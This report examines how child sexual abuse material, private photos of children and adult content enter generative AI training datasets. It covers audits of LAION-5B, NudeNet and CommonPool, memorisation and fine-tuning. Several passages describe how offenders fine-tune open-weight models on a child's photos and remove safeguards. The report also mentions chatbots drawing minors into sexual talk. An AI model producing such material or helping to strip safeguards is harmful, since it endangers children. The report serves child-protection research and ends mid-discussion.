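# Harmful training data and unsafe AI outputs affecting children

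## How can training data harm children?

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) models learn to produce text, images, audio or video from very large collections of examples. Developers take most of these examples from the public web, in quantities too large for people to review. The examples can include images of child sexual abuse, pornography, private photographs of children and a great deal of writing unsuitable for children. A model that learns from this material may produce something that harms a child. However, a harmful output alone is weak evidence of harmful training data, because a model with unremarkable data can also harm a child if a user gives it a classmate's photograph or a company offers an adult chatbot to teenagers.

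In this report, a child, or minor, is a person under 18. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images or video showing the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child. AI-generated CSAM is CSAM that somebody made or altered with a generative model, with or without a real child's likeness. Legal definitions vary, and some don't require a real child, as Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) note in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*. In the UK, possessing or generating CSAM is illegal even if the child is wholly invented, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. US federal law covers invented children more narrowly.

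Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff (2023) warned in *Generative ML and CSAM* that people were already using openly available image models to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the CyberTipline for reports of suspected child sexual exploitation, received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. However, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon's AI services and contained no actionable information. Of the remainder, more than 12,000 concerned CSAM that companies said they had identified in training data, and more than 7,000 concerned users who had generated or possessed AI-generated CSAM. The 12,000 reports are direct evidence that abuse images reach training collections, but they do not show whether any model learned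 from those images before the companies found them.

### What a model learns from examples

Nearly all current models use deep learning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as learning from examples instead of hand-written instructions. A model contains layers of simple processing units, and the strengths of the connections between them are numbers called weights or parameters. Whenever the model makes an error in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. In an image model, the early layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects, without anyone writing a rule for what a face is.

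A text-to-image model learns from pictures paired with captions. In the common design, training adds random noise to a picture, and the model learns to estimate that noise using the caption. After millions or billions of pairs, its weights link words to visual patterns. In use, it starts from pure noise and a user's written request (the prompt) and removes noise step by step until a picture remains. The model can combine concepts that appeared only separately in its training data (composition), so the picture need not resemble any single training example, although the model sometimes reproduces an example almost exactly (memorisation). *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard practice, in which the developer trains the noise-removing network from scratch but uses ready-made components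 to encode the text and the image. Even if the developer's own dataset contains no harmful material, those components were trained on someone else's data.

Chatbots run on language models, which learn chiefly by predicting the next fragment of a text from the fragments before it. To predict well, a model has to learn grammar and facts, as well as tone and how a given type of exchange usually continues. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of a model that can write Romantic poetry because its training data contained enough of it. In the same way, a model can learn to produce sexual role-play or the messages of an adult who is grooming a child (building trust in order to abuse them). Prediction alone does not teach the model to adjust to the reader's age.

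### From web page to released model

Material usually enters training data through a web crawl. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, copies large parts of the public web into archives, and dataset makers search these archives for images with a short text description. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) trace how a personal photograph moves from a website to the archive, then to a table of links, a downloaded dataset and finally a model. Anything on a public page can be collected this way, including abuse images and pornography. They examined CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion image-text pairs, and found children's names and faces in it, along with birth certificates, passports and information on their health. The person who uploads a picture is often not the person in it, so a child may have had no say at any point.

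Harmful images can also get through the next stage, selection. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes a public dataset whose subsets helped to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its makers began with about 50 billion images and kept just under 6 billion. The filter that removed most of the images measured how well each picture matched its caption, so a harmful image with an accurate caption could easily pass. The makers tried to remove illegal content, but they kept suspected pornography and tagged it so that users could decide for themselves. They warned that harmful images were likely to remain and that nobody should treat the dataset as a finished product. Some links to illegal content did remain, and LAION, the organisation behind the dataset, withdrew it in 2023 after an outside researcher reported them.

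LAION withdrew links rather than images, because image-text datasets of this type often contain no images. LAION's *Questions, answered* describes its datasets as indexes to the internet. The organisation downloaded each picture to score it against its caption, then discarded the picture and published only the web address and the text. Anyone who wants to train a model must download the images again. A list of links is far smaller than the pictures, and its publisher neither stores nor distributes them, but every user of the list may unknowingly copy abuse images onto their own machines. Two users may also not receive the same dataset, because links stop working. When Hong and colleagues followed the links in a sample of CommonPool, 21.4% no longer worked.

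Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, exposes the model to whatever data remains after selection. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, so starting again to correct a mistake in the data is expensive.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen dataset. A company might fine-tune on radiological images to build a medical tool, or on romantic dialogue to build a companion chatbot. This data can introduce harmful content that the pretraining data left out. Developers also fine-tune models on the outputs of other models, so faults in one model's answers can pass to the next. Offenders fine-tune widely shared models on existing abuse images to produce new images of the same children, according to *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), guidelines that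 the child-safety organisation Thorn drew up with All Tech Is Human and several AI companies.

Human ratings are used at about the same stage. People compare or score a model's answers, and training then makes the kinds of answer they favoured more likely. If the raters' instructions allow a flirtatious reply to a user who has said she is thirteen, or if raters prefer the warmer and more compliant of two answers, the model will learn to behave that way. Searching the web data won't reveal the cause, because the behaviour came from the ratings.

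Before release, a developer normally builds the model into a product with an interface and often adds filters that block harmful requests or outputs. Decisions at this stage determine much of what a child can encounter, even if the model receives no further training. The most important decision is whether to release the model with closed or open weights. Users can reach a closed-weight model only through its developer's service, where the developer can watch for abuse, refuse requests and shut accounts. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. After the download, as Mai and colleagues explain, the developer cannot see how the model is used, and users can easily remove many of its safeguards. The developer also cannot recall the model. For these reasons, the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*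 ranks careful selection of training data among the two most important measures for such models, though the institute describes this ranking as its researchers' best guess.

After releasing a model, developers gather feedback from users and fine-tune the model again, so conversations with the public, including minors, can become training data.

### Three kinds of harmful material

The material that enters along this path differs in kind, and what removes one kind may do nothing about another.

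Illegal images of child sexual abuse are the clearest example of harmful training data and have no legitimate place in a training set. Developers can find images already known to the authorities through hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Written exploitation, such as grooming messages and sexual extortion threats, is harder to identify because image fingerprints cannot detect it. Thorn groups such messages and threats with child sexual abuse material under the wider heading of child sexual exploitation material.

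Much more of the material is lawful and becomes dangerous only in combination or in the wrong setting. Creţu and colleagues split the US definition of CSAM into two concepts, a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct. A model that has learned each concept from separate, legal pictures may be able to combine them, so deleting every illegal image would not be enough. Thorn therefore advises developers of open models to keep depictions of children out of any image, video or audio dataset that contains adult sexual content. The drawback is that a general image model needs ordinary pictures of children to draw a playground or a family. Some pictures are also hard to classify. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) gives children's medical images as an example. In text, the setting matters more than the combination. Sexual role-play that adults write for other adults is lawful in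 many places, but a chatbot that has learned from it can respond to a twelve-year-old in the same way.

Instructions and ratings can teach a model the wrong conduct without containing anything offensive. A rating, for example, can be a single mark beside an answer. This material comes from the developer or its contractors rather than the web, so a content filter will miss it, but the developer knows exactly where it is and can change it.

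### Two ways a child comes to harm

Training data can harm the children it depicts. For survivors of abuse, the use of their images as training data is part of the injury. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK hotline that finds and removes CSAM, writes about a survivor it calls "Olivia" in *The horror and the heartbreak* (2024). A visitor to a forum where offenders share abuse images asked whether anyone had fine-tuned a model on her yet. Such a model can depict a known victim in scenes that never happened, years after the original crime.

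Other depicted children never appeared in any abuse image. Someone used an AI tool to sexualise an ordinary photograph of them. The photograph is typically supplied when the tool is used, so removing it from a training set would not have helped, although the model did learn about naked bodies from its training data. NCMEC counts more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated CSAM identified in 2024 and 2025, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life. Survey evidence suggests a far larger number. Kale and colleagues cite a Thorn survey in which 1 in 17 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 reported that someone had made deepfake nude images of them. Girls are the main targets, and were depicted in 97% of the illegal AI-generated images that IWF (2026) assessed. The IWF also recorded 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. Its figures show a steep rise but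 do not measure how much material exists, because a hotline can count only what reaches its analysts.

Images of invented children cause harm less directly. Investigators must work out whether a picture shows a real child in danger, and convincing fakes take up their time. Thorn also argues that such material adds to demand and makes child abuse seem normal.

Children can also be harmed as users, when a chatbot gives them unsafe output. It may draw a minor into a sexual conversation or encourage a child in distress to self-harm. This can happen without any image being involved and without a third person intending harm. The same reply may be acceptable for an adult but harmful to a child, so it is difficult to say how much of the harm is due to the training data and how much to the company that let a child use the product. Reporting figures are of little help. NCMEC's 2025 total includes just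 over 3,000 reports of other uses of generative AI in child exploitation, including exploitation by chat, but this category does not separate a chatbot's own conduct from that of an adult who uses AI to deceive a child.

### How to read a detector's score

Nobody can inspect billions of items by hand, so developers depend on automated detectors. Three measures describe how well a detector works. Suppose a developer runs a detector on 100,000 images, of which 100 are harmful. The counts below are invented.

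| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful images that the detector flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless images that it wrongly flags, here 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. Precision, the share of flagged images that are harmful, is only 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%, even though the other two rates look good. It is this low because harmless images outnumber harmful ones by almost a thousand to one. On a dataset the size of LAION-5B, a 1% false positive rate would flag about 58 million harmless images, which someone would have to check or discard.

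High recall can mislead in the same way. CommonPool's makers used a face detector to find and blur the people in their images, and in their own test it had a recall of about 91% and a precision of about 76%. Hong and colleagues estimate that it still missed real human faces in at least 100 million images, which they could check by looking at a sample. Almost nobody may check abuse images this way. Kale and colleagues note that no standard test collection of CSAM exists, because developers and researchers cannot legally hold one. Developers therefore have no comparable way to count the abuse images their detectors miss.

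## What have audits found in public image datasets?

Outsiders can audit a dataset only if its makers publish it, so most of the evidence about image-text datasets comes from those released by the German nonprofit LAION. In 2021 LAION released LAION-400M, which had about 414 million image-text pairs and a public search page. Users soon complained that harmless searches returned pornography. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe investigated these complaints in *Multimodal datasets* (2021). They searched for everyday words for women, nationalities and relatives. Many of the results came from pornographic websites, and some showed rape.

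The search results might have reflected biases in the model that ranked the images, so the three researchers downloaded the list of links and captions and counted entries themselves. One everyday word appeared in 34,516 captions, and 11,782 of those entries (34%) also had a sexual or violent term in the caption or web address. LAION had automatically labelled each entry with an estimate of whether the image was sexually explicit or otherwise unsafe. Of the 11,782 entries, 164 were labelled "unsafe" and 9,327 "unlikely". The researchers' word list was crude and some of its terms have innocent meanings, so some of the entries labelled "unlikely" were probably harmless. Even so, the mismatch between the word list and the labels was large enough to make the labels a doubtful basis for filtering.

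These counts covered pornography, not CSAM, but Birhane and colleagues warned that datasets of this size also capture illegal images, and that a model might memorise them. They expected the problem to grow because collecting links is much cheaper than checking them. LAION estimated that every $5,000 in donations would add at least a billion pairs. Checking even a small part of LAION-400M gave the researchers nausea and headaches, and they worked away from their offices so that colleagues would not see the images. Google built its image generator Imagen on a LAION dataset but decided in 2022 not to release it after an audit found pornography and racist slurs in the data, O'Brien and Hadero reported for the Associated Press. That same year, LAION published LAION-5B, about fourteen times as large as LAION-400M.

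### The Stanford audit of LAION-5B

People suspected that LAION's data contained CSAM well before anyone measured it. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) quotes a LAION engineer who wrote in a 2021 chat that the team had tried to remove such links but could not guarantee it had found them all. In August 2022 someone reported a suspicious entry to Hugging Face, the platform that distributed LAION-5B, and waited seven months for an answer. When AI researcher Alex Champandard raised the issue publicly, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist replied that people had spent a lot of time looking for CSAM and had found none.

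Champandard also alerted David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory and co-author of the earlier Stanford warning about open image models. Thiel told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that the first sample he checked produced no matches. He continued because the evidence until then was anecdotal. Nobody had established whether CSAM was there, because anyone who looked for it risked breaking the law. He started in September 2023 and published the results that December.

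Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined four methods that let the researchers avoid looking at the images. He first selected the parts of the dataset that seemed most likely to contain CSAM. He sent their web addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft hash-matching service that fetches each picture itself, so Stanford's computers never downloaded the pictures for this check. The service accepted about five addresses a second by default, so checking all 5.85 billion entries would have taken about 37 years.

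He passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity that can view and verify suspected CSAM. Its staff rejected false matches and noted images in which they could not judge the person's age. Thiel then used the confirmed images as starting points for a similarity search, which compares numerical descriptions of what pictures show and so can find related entries without anyone opening them. C3P verified the images first partly because an innocent photograph among the starting points would have misdirected the search. In one segment of the dataset, 27 matches led to 2,773 candidates, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*. Thiel also checked the new candidates with PhotoDNA.

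One of the other two methods used a classifier from Thorn to estimate whether images without a PhotoDNA match might be abuse images not yet on any list. C3P reviewed the classifier's strongest results. For the other method, NCMEC gave Thiel access to a list of exact fingerprints, which he could compare with fingerprints already stored in the dataset's metadata.

Thiel found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them. The remaining 2,218 are unconfirmed rather than disproved. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports that C3P confirmed matches "where possible".

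Some of the images came from mainstream social media sites, even though many large platforms scan for known CSAM. According to Thiel, platforms usually scan a picture when somebody uploads it, so one uploaded before the platform introduced scanning, or before a hotline added the picture's fingerprint to a list, can stay online for years. A web crawl collects these old pictures along with new ones.

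LAION (2023) responded that it had "a zero tolerance policy for illegal content" and took its datasets offline. It later complained that Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months, but that it had learned of the findings from a journalist one day before publication and could have acted sooner with an earlier warning. Thiel criticised LAION for designing its original filters without a child-safety organisation, which could have helped it exclude every image already on the fingerprint lists. LAION now largely agrees. After its own investigation, it concluded that filters alone were not reliable enough and advised other dataset makers to obtain fingerprint lists from expert organisations.

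### How much CSAM did LAION-5B contain?

LAION and Thiel disagree about the total, though their published figures measure different things. Thiel's report stated that anyone holding a copy of LAION-5B in late 2023 possessed "thousands of illegal images". LAION puts the number of links to suspected CSAM at between one and two thousand and says its results refute claims of "many thousands".

| Figure | What it counts | What it can miss |
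|---:|---|---|
| 1,008 | Images that Thiel found and outside organisations validated | Images that had gone offline or that nobody could verify |
| 2,236 | Links that LAION matched to lists of known or suspected images, whether or not the links still worked | Images on no list, and altered copies of listed images |
| 3,226 | All suspected instances that Thiel found with his four methods | Images in parts of the dataset that he did not check |

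LAION obtained its figure in 2024, while preparing a cleaned version called Re-LAION-5B. C3P and the IWF gave it about 16.2 million fingerprints, and Thiel supplied another 3,114. LAION compared these with fingerprints it had computed for its own images in early 2023. C3P's list produced 1,129 matches, the IWF's 18 and Thiel's 1,714. The matches add up to 2,861, so several hundred links must have matched more than one list.

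LAION's fingerprints have the advantage of covering pictures that were still online in early 2023 but had disappeared by the time Thiel started work that autumn. LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" because many of the matched links were probably dead by 2024. It reasons that Thiel relied on the same C3P information and found 1,008 working links, so the other 1,228 are very likely dead. This is a fair argument about what somebody could download from the list in 2024. It is weaker evidence of what earlier users trained on, since a dead link may have worked when they downloaded the dataset.

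The bound also applies only to images that somebody had already found. Hotlines and police add an image's fingerprint to a list after they find the image and judge it illegal, so an abuse photograph that has never reached them will not match. The lists are also still growing. The Internet Watch Foundation supplied LAION with 2.2 million fingerprints in 2024, and its *AI-generated child sexual abuse* now puts the list at over 3 million. A new comparison could therefore find more CSAM in the original LAION-5B.

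LAION's comparison could also miss altered copies because it used exact fingerprints, which depend on all the data in an image file. Cropping or resizing a picture, or merely saving it in another format, produces an entirely different fingerprint. PhotoDNA uses perceptual fingerprints, which reflect how a picture looks and so tolerate small changes. Thiel also used exact fingerprints, but described them as "not the most desirable way to do it". At least 1,400 of the 3,114 fingerprints from Thiel matched nothing in LAION's records. Some may belong to files that had changed, and others to images that were never in the dataset, but the published counts don't show how many belong to each group.

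Thiel's estimate of how much CSAM he missed is less precise. About 30% of the links he checked were already dead. If CSAM had disappeared at the same rate as other images, the original total would have been about 43% higher than what he found, consistent with his statement that the true number was perhaps 30% to 50% larger. He expected CSAM to disappear faster, because hotlines work to have it removed. His "gut feeling" was that the dataset had contained two to five times what he found, partly because it held many intimate pictures of people whose age nobody could determine. He gives other reasons to expect an undercount, including incomplete fingerprint lists and inaccurate classifiers.

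His guess implies that the 1,008 validated images are part of a total of about 2,000 to 5,000. LAION's figure of 2,236 is within that range, so the two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Thiel told Hendrix that the total was "not massively bigger" than what he had detected. The evidence supports a minimum of about a thousand and makes a total in the low thousands plausible. It does not establish a maximum, because neither side searched the whole dataset for abuse images that were not already on a list. Even 5,000 images would be less than one in a million of LAION-5B's entries.

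### Abuse images in a dataset for safety tools

CSAM can be far more concentrated in a smaller dataset. In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection published an audit of NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornography websites. The audit, *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, reports nearly 680 images known or suspected to be CSAM or other harmful material showing minors. That is about one image in a thousand, well over a thousand times the rate implied by Thiel's 3,226 suspected instances in LAION-5B. More than 120 of the images showed victims whom the authorities had identified or whose images were already known, including survivors in Canada and the United States.

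The difference is unsurprising because NudeNet's makers gathered pictures of naked people from sources that often do not verify anyone's age, whereas LAION-5B covers all kinds of subjects. C3P also combined image matching with manual review, which Stanford's researchers could not legally do. Like LAION, however, C3P did not look for abuse images that were new to it, so NudeNet may have contained more than C3P found.

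NudeNet was meant to help keep such images away from people. Researchers used it to develop tools that detect sexually explicit content, and 404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images* notes that it was used to train a nudity classifier. It had been available for download since June 2019, more than six years before C3P published its findings. C3P found over 250 academic works that cited or used the dataset, or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 projects it examined more closely, 13 had used the images and 29 had relied on the classifier or model. The researchers who downloaded the images may have held CSAM without knowing it. Those who used only the classifier did not need to hold the images, but their work still relied on a tool trained on them.

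C3P considers the problem largely preventable, because some of the images were already known and comparing the dataset with existing lists would have found them. It asked the site that distributed NudeNet to remove the images, and they are no longer available there. It also recommended that university ethics boards ask researchers where their training data comes from. People who download an established dataset may assume that its makers or earlier users have checked it, but NudeNet went unchecked for six years.

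*No Safe Dose* (2026) studies how unsafe training images affect image generators. The researchers also published safety labels for large numbers of images in widely used datasets, which developers can use to find and remove violent or sexual pictures. The labels do not cover CSAM, because the researchers lack C3P's powers and could not legally train or evaluate models on it. None of these audits cover video datasets.

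### Private photographs of children

Most pictures of children in these datasets are lawful, so checking the datasets against lists of abuse images will not find them. Pictures of children were a concern before LAION existed. *Large image datasets* (2020) identified pictures of infants and children in at least 30 categories of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that was released in 2009 and became standard in image recognition. Some of the categories, such as cradles and bibs, were mostly pictures of babies. Thiel's report also questioned the use of even the most harmless photographs of children, according to PBS.

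In June 2024, Human Rights Watch (2024) reported finding 170 such photographs in LAION-5B, showing children from at least ten Brazilian states. One showed a two-year-old touching her newborn sister's fingers, and the caption and data embedded in the file gave both children's names and the exact location of the hospital. A month later, Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) reported another 190 photographs, from every Australian state and territory. Many of the pictures came from family blogs, schools or hired photographers, and Human Rights Watch could not find them through an ordinary online search. One was a frame from a YouTube video that its creator had set to "unlisted" to keep it out of the site's search results. Others showed First Nations children, whose communities may restrict the reproduction of photographs of people who have died.

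By September the total had risen to 358 Brazilian and 362 Australian children, according to Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024). The organisation had looked at fewer than about 5,900 entries, less than 0.0001% of LAION-5B. Finding 720 children in so few suggests that very many more remain. But Human Rights Watch does not claim to have chosen the entries at random, so nobody can calculate a total for the dataset from this result.

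LAION accepted that the photographs were in its dataset and removed the links. It says that it received 399 links from Human Rights Watch and deleted them all as a precaution, although it could confirm private information in only some of them. It disagreed about responsibility, arguing that families protect children best by taking the pictures off the web, since deleting a link leaves the photograph online for others to collect. Deleting a link does leave the photograph online, but a family can take it down only if they know it is public and control the website, so a parent can't easily remove a photograph that a school posted ten years ago.

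LAION also disputed that models trained on LAION-5B could reproduce personal data exactly. This is hard to maintain as a general claim, because Hong and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers obtained almost identical copies of training images from Stable Diffusion. Human Rights Watch goes further than its evidence when it links the photographs to sexual deepfakes. It describes at least 85 girls in Brazil and about 50 in Melbourne who reported such images, but in those cases the perpetrators took the girls' pictures from social media and altered them with AI tools. Human Rights Watch does not show that the tools were trained on the photographs it found in LAION-5B, or that the tools would have worked less well without them.

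Hong and colleagues audited a random sample of CommonPool, so their counts can be scaled up to estimate totals for the whole dataset. In April 2025 they downloaded 0.1% of it, or 12.8 million entries. To find children's data, they searched captions for relevant words and looked at entries from websites for children. They checked by hand all 315 entries from sites that belong to certified US schemes for protecting children's privacy. Fourteen showed a child's face and fourteen contained a name. Fourteen entries in the sample correspond to about 14,000 in all of CommonPool, but this estimate is rough because the count is so small.

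The true number of children's faces in CommonPool is certainly much higher, because most photographs of children are not on certified children's websites. The keyword search found some of the most sensitive material in news articles and blogs. One picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, and the caption gave the child's full name and medical condition. The parents may well have agreed to its use in an article, but not necessarily to its use in training AI. A crawler copies the picture and caption without a record of what the family allowed. Hong and colleagues treat their findings as a lower limit, partly because they analysed only English text and their software for detecting personal information misses much of it.

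When families or websites withdraw pictures, other people have often already downloaded them. Websites had blocked access to 19% of the CommonPool links that no longer worked in 2025. Anyone who had downloaded the dataset earlier could still have the pictures, and Hugging Face had recorded 2.2 million downloads of CommonPool and its related datasets. CommonPool's makers intended it for academic research, but its licence does not forbid commercial use. Hong and colleagues could not determine whether any popular commercial model was trained on it, because companies often do not disclose their training data.

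### What closed datasets hide

Companies that keep their data private have received far less outside scrutiny than LAION, but their data may be no cleaner. Thiel suspects that other image generators have the same problem "to varying degrees", and says he could examine LAION-5B only because its makers had been open about it. OpenAI told O'Brien and Hadero that it does not use LAION's data, but a company that crawls the same public web pages can pick up the same pictures without using a LAION dataset.

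Private datasets can also contain material that LAION could not easily reach. Meta trained its generative models on public posts from its own platforms, including photographs of children that adults had shared from their accounts, according to *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children* (2026). Outsiders cannot count these photographs the way Hong and colleagues did for CommonPool. The best evidence about CSAM in private datasets comes from the companies' own reports to NCMEC. These reports cover what a company found and chose to describe, but not how much data it searched or how many images its detectors missed. A company that does not search its data will also have no CSAM to report, even if the data contains some. Marcus Rogers, a digital forensics researcher at Purdue University, told 404 Media that "companies just don't want to know".

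Publicity after an audit may make developers less willing to disclose their training data. LAION lost access to its main dataset for eight months and made headlines around the world, while developers who had published nothing about their data faced no comparable scrutiny. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their work could encourage companies to disclose less. Thiel told Hendrix that developers had improved newer versions of Stable Diffusion in some respects but revealed less about how they trained them. He would prefer that companies open their training data to public audit, even when they keep the model closed.

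An auditor who has only the model, and not the dataset, cannot yet recover a list of the images it was trained on. Researchers can sometimes test whether a model was trained on a particular picture or person, but they must already know which one to look for. Other methods make a model reproduce pictures it has memorised. Mai and colleagues report that these methods currently depend on knowing the original captions or a good deal about the training data, which a closed developer withholds.

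## Why can image models produce abuse imagery, and how much is due to their data?

An audit can show that a dataset contained abuse images, but not what a model learned from them. Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* describes two known ways a general-purpose image model becomes able to produce CSAM. The training data may contain enough CSAM for the model to learn it directly, or the model may combine adult sexual content with ordinary pictures of children. Users can also give a model this ability later by fine-tuning it on pictures they choose. Deleting abuse images from a dataset prevents direct learning, but not combination or later fine-tuning.

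### Direct learning and composition

Image models usually learn a subject by direct learning, as when a model learns to draw lighthouses from captioned photographs of them. A well-trained model can generate the concepts in its data, so Creţu and colleagues treat removing CSAM from the training data as the least a developer must do. Nobody has established how many abuse images a model needs to learn this way. The number probably depends on what else the model has learned, since a model that already draws towers well needs fewer photographs of lighthouses.

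Removing a subject completely from the training data can stop a model from producing it. Creţu and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers removed pictures of people from an image model's training data and afterwards could not get the model to draw a person. This is good evidence that data limits what a model can produce. However, few users want an image generator that cannot draw people, and developers who keep people in the data have to deal with composition, the model's ability to combine concepts it learned separately.

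Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied composition in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, using images simple enough to control completely. Each image showed a single circle or triangle that was red or blue and large or small, giving eight possible combinations. The researchers trained models on four of them and then asked for the other four. For example, a model trained on large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small red circles might have to draw a small blue triangle.

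With enough training, the models drew the combinations that were missing from their data, though those that differed most from the training examples took longest. The models failed for a long time and then improved quickly. The researchers' explanation is that a picture is correct only if every attribute is correct, so the chances of getting each one right multiply. A model that gets shape, colour and size each right half the time gets all three right in about 13% of pictures, while one that gets each right 90% of the time gets all three right in 73%. When the researchers made a concept rarer in the training data, the models needed many more training steps to use it in new combinations.

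For AI-generated CSAM, this suggests that how well a model has learned each separate concept matters more than whether it trained on the combination. Web data contains many ordinary pictures of children and a lot of adult pornography, so a model can learn both well. But coloured shapes are easy to combine, because a triangle looks the same in red as in blue. Concepts in photographs are harder to separate. A model whose training images show penguins only on ice may draw one in a desert badly, with snow around its feet. The experiment shows that a model can combine concepts without a direct example, but not how accurately it will combine any particular pair in photographs.

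### What users add by fine-tuning

Creţu and colleagues distinguish between misusing an unmodified model through written requests alone and altering its weights first. Altering the weights usually requires an open-weight model, although some companies let customers fine-tune their closed-weight models. One kind of fine-tuning teaches a model to draw a specific subject, such as the user's own dog, in new settings. An offender can do the same with a particular child, using only ordinary, non-abusive photographs.

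A single image has almost no effect among the billions used in pretraining, but it can change a model far more when it is one of a thousand used in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also costs much less. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes a common method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on, which people can copy and share separately. The foundation's analysts counted 202 such models in a single offender forum they examined in December 2025. Some reproduced the likenesses of identified abuse victims, and others those of child actors and young athletes.

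Several people may have contributed to a model's training data by the time an offender uses it. Thorn examined an early open-weight version of Stable Diffusion and found that the variants most popular with offenders had been trained further on adult sexual content. Hobbyists and informal groups made most of these variants, and some offenders then added abuse images of their own.

Thorn therefore thinks that better curation by Stable Diffusion's original developers would probably have had a limited effect unless the hobbyists had taken the same care. Thorn acknowledges that this is a guess, and it still considers the original developers' precautions essential. The concession is significant because Thorn campaigns for clean training data. Developers who remove every abuse image from their training data can still release a model that others easily adapt to generate abuse imagery.

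### When a model reproduces a training image

Known victims face a further risk from memorisation, because a model may reproduce an actual picture of them. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. They took the 350,000 most frequently repeated pictures in the training data of an early Stable Diffusion model and generated 500 images from each picture's caption, 175 million in all. If a caption kept producing almost the same image, they compared that image with the original. They recovered about a hundred training pictures, more than half of them photographs of a recognisable person.

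Memorisation was rare, and repetition was the main cause. The researchers most often recovered pictures that appeared at least 100 times in the training data. But they had searched among repeated pictures, so this may exaggerate how much repetition a model needs. They also tested Google's Imagen on 500 unusual pictures and recovered three that appeared only once in its data.

Removing duplicates from the training data helps but has not stopped models from reproducing training images. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, recovered training images from Midjourney's fourth version and from Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had removed duplicates. Many were copies that differed from the original only in some details, such as the pattern on a product, and a simple comparison with the original can miss them.

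*Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why memorisation is not more common. It found that a model learns to produce good new images early in training and starts to copy its examples only later. With more training data, copying starts later still, while good new images appear at about the same point. Developers who train on a very large dataset can therefore stop before most copying begins. The finding also implies that copying can begin early in fine-tuning, where the dataset is small.

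Repetition is a particular concern for survivors because offenders copy and repost the same images for years. Thiel found identical abuse images repeated in LAION-5B and warned that repetition strengthens a model's learning of specific victims. It is not known whether any model has memorised one of these images. Researchers cannot lawfully run the experiment by Carlini and colleagues on abuse images, because every successful result would be CSAM.

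### How much did the abuse images in LAION-5B contribute?

The 1,008 validated images from Thiel's audit make up one in 5.8 million of LAION-5B's 5.85 billion entries, and the 2,236 links that LAION matched make up one in 2.6 million. Developers trained models on subsets of the dataset, so the share in a given model's training data could have been higher, or zero. Even if a subset a tenth as large had contained all 2,236 links, abuse images would have been about one in 260,000 examples.

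At these proportions, abuse images probably did not teach a model most of what it needs to produce CSAM, but they could still have had an effect. Carlini and colleagues found that the early Stable Diffusion model they tested sometimes memorised a picture that appeared 100 times among its training images, of which there were about 160 million. That is one example in 1.6 million. The comparison is imperfect because a hundred copies of one picture mainly teach the model that picture, while a thousand different pictures would teach it something more general.

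In his 2023 audit, Thiel wrote that the amount of CSAM he found did not necessarily mean it had greatly affected the model's output, since the model could already combine the concepts of children and sexual activity. He thought it probably still had some influence. Thorn adds that a model trained with CSAM will have different weights than if it had been trained without it, so the abuse images have affected everything the model generates. This is true and may matter a great deal to the people in the images, but it is weak evidence that the images made the model more capable of producing abuse imagery, because removing any other thousand pictures would change the weights too.

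The alternative view is that adult content and ordinary pictures of children are enough for a model to produce abuse imagery. Okawa and colleagues' results support this in principle, and LAION-5B contained plenty of both. Offenders also prefer versions of models that have had further training on adult content, which should add little if the ability came mainly from abuse images in the original data. But they may simply prefer more realistic pictures, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

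Researchers would settle the matter if they trained two models on datasets that differed only in whether they included the abuse images, then compared how often each model produced CSAM. Creţu and colleagues provide a way to express the difference. If *r* is the probability that one request produces the unwanted image, the probability that at least one of *n* independent requests produces it is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

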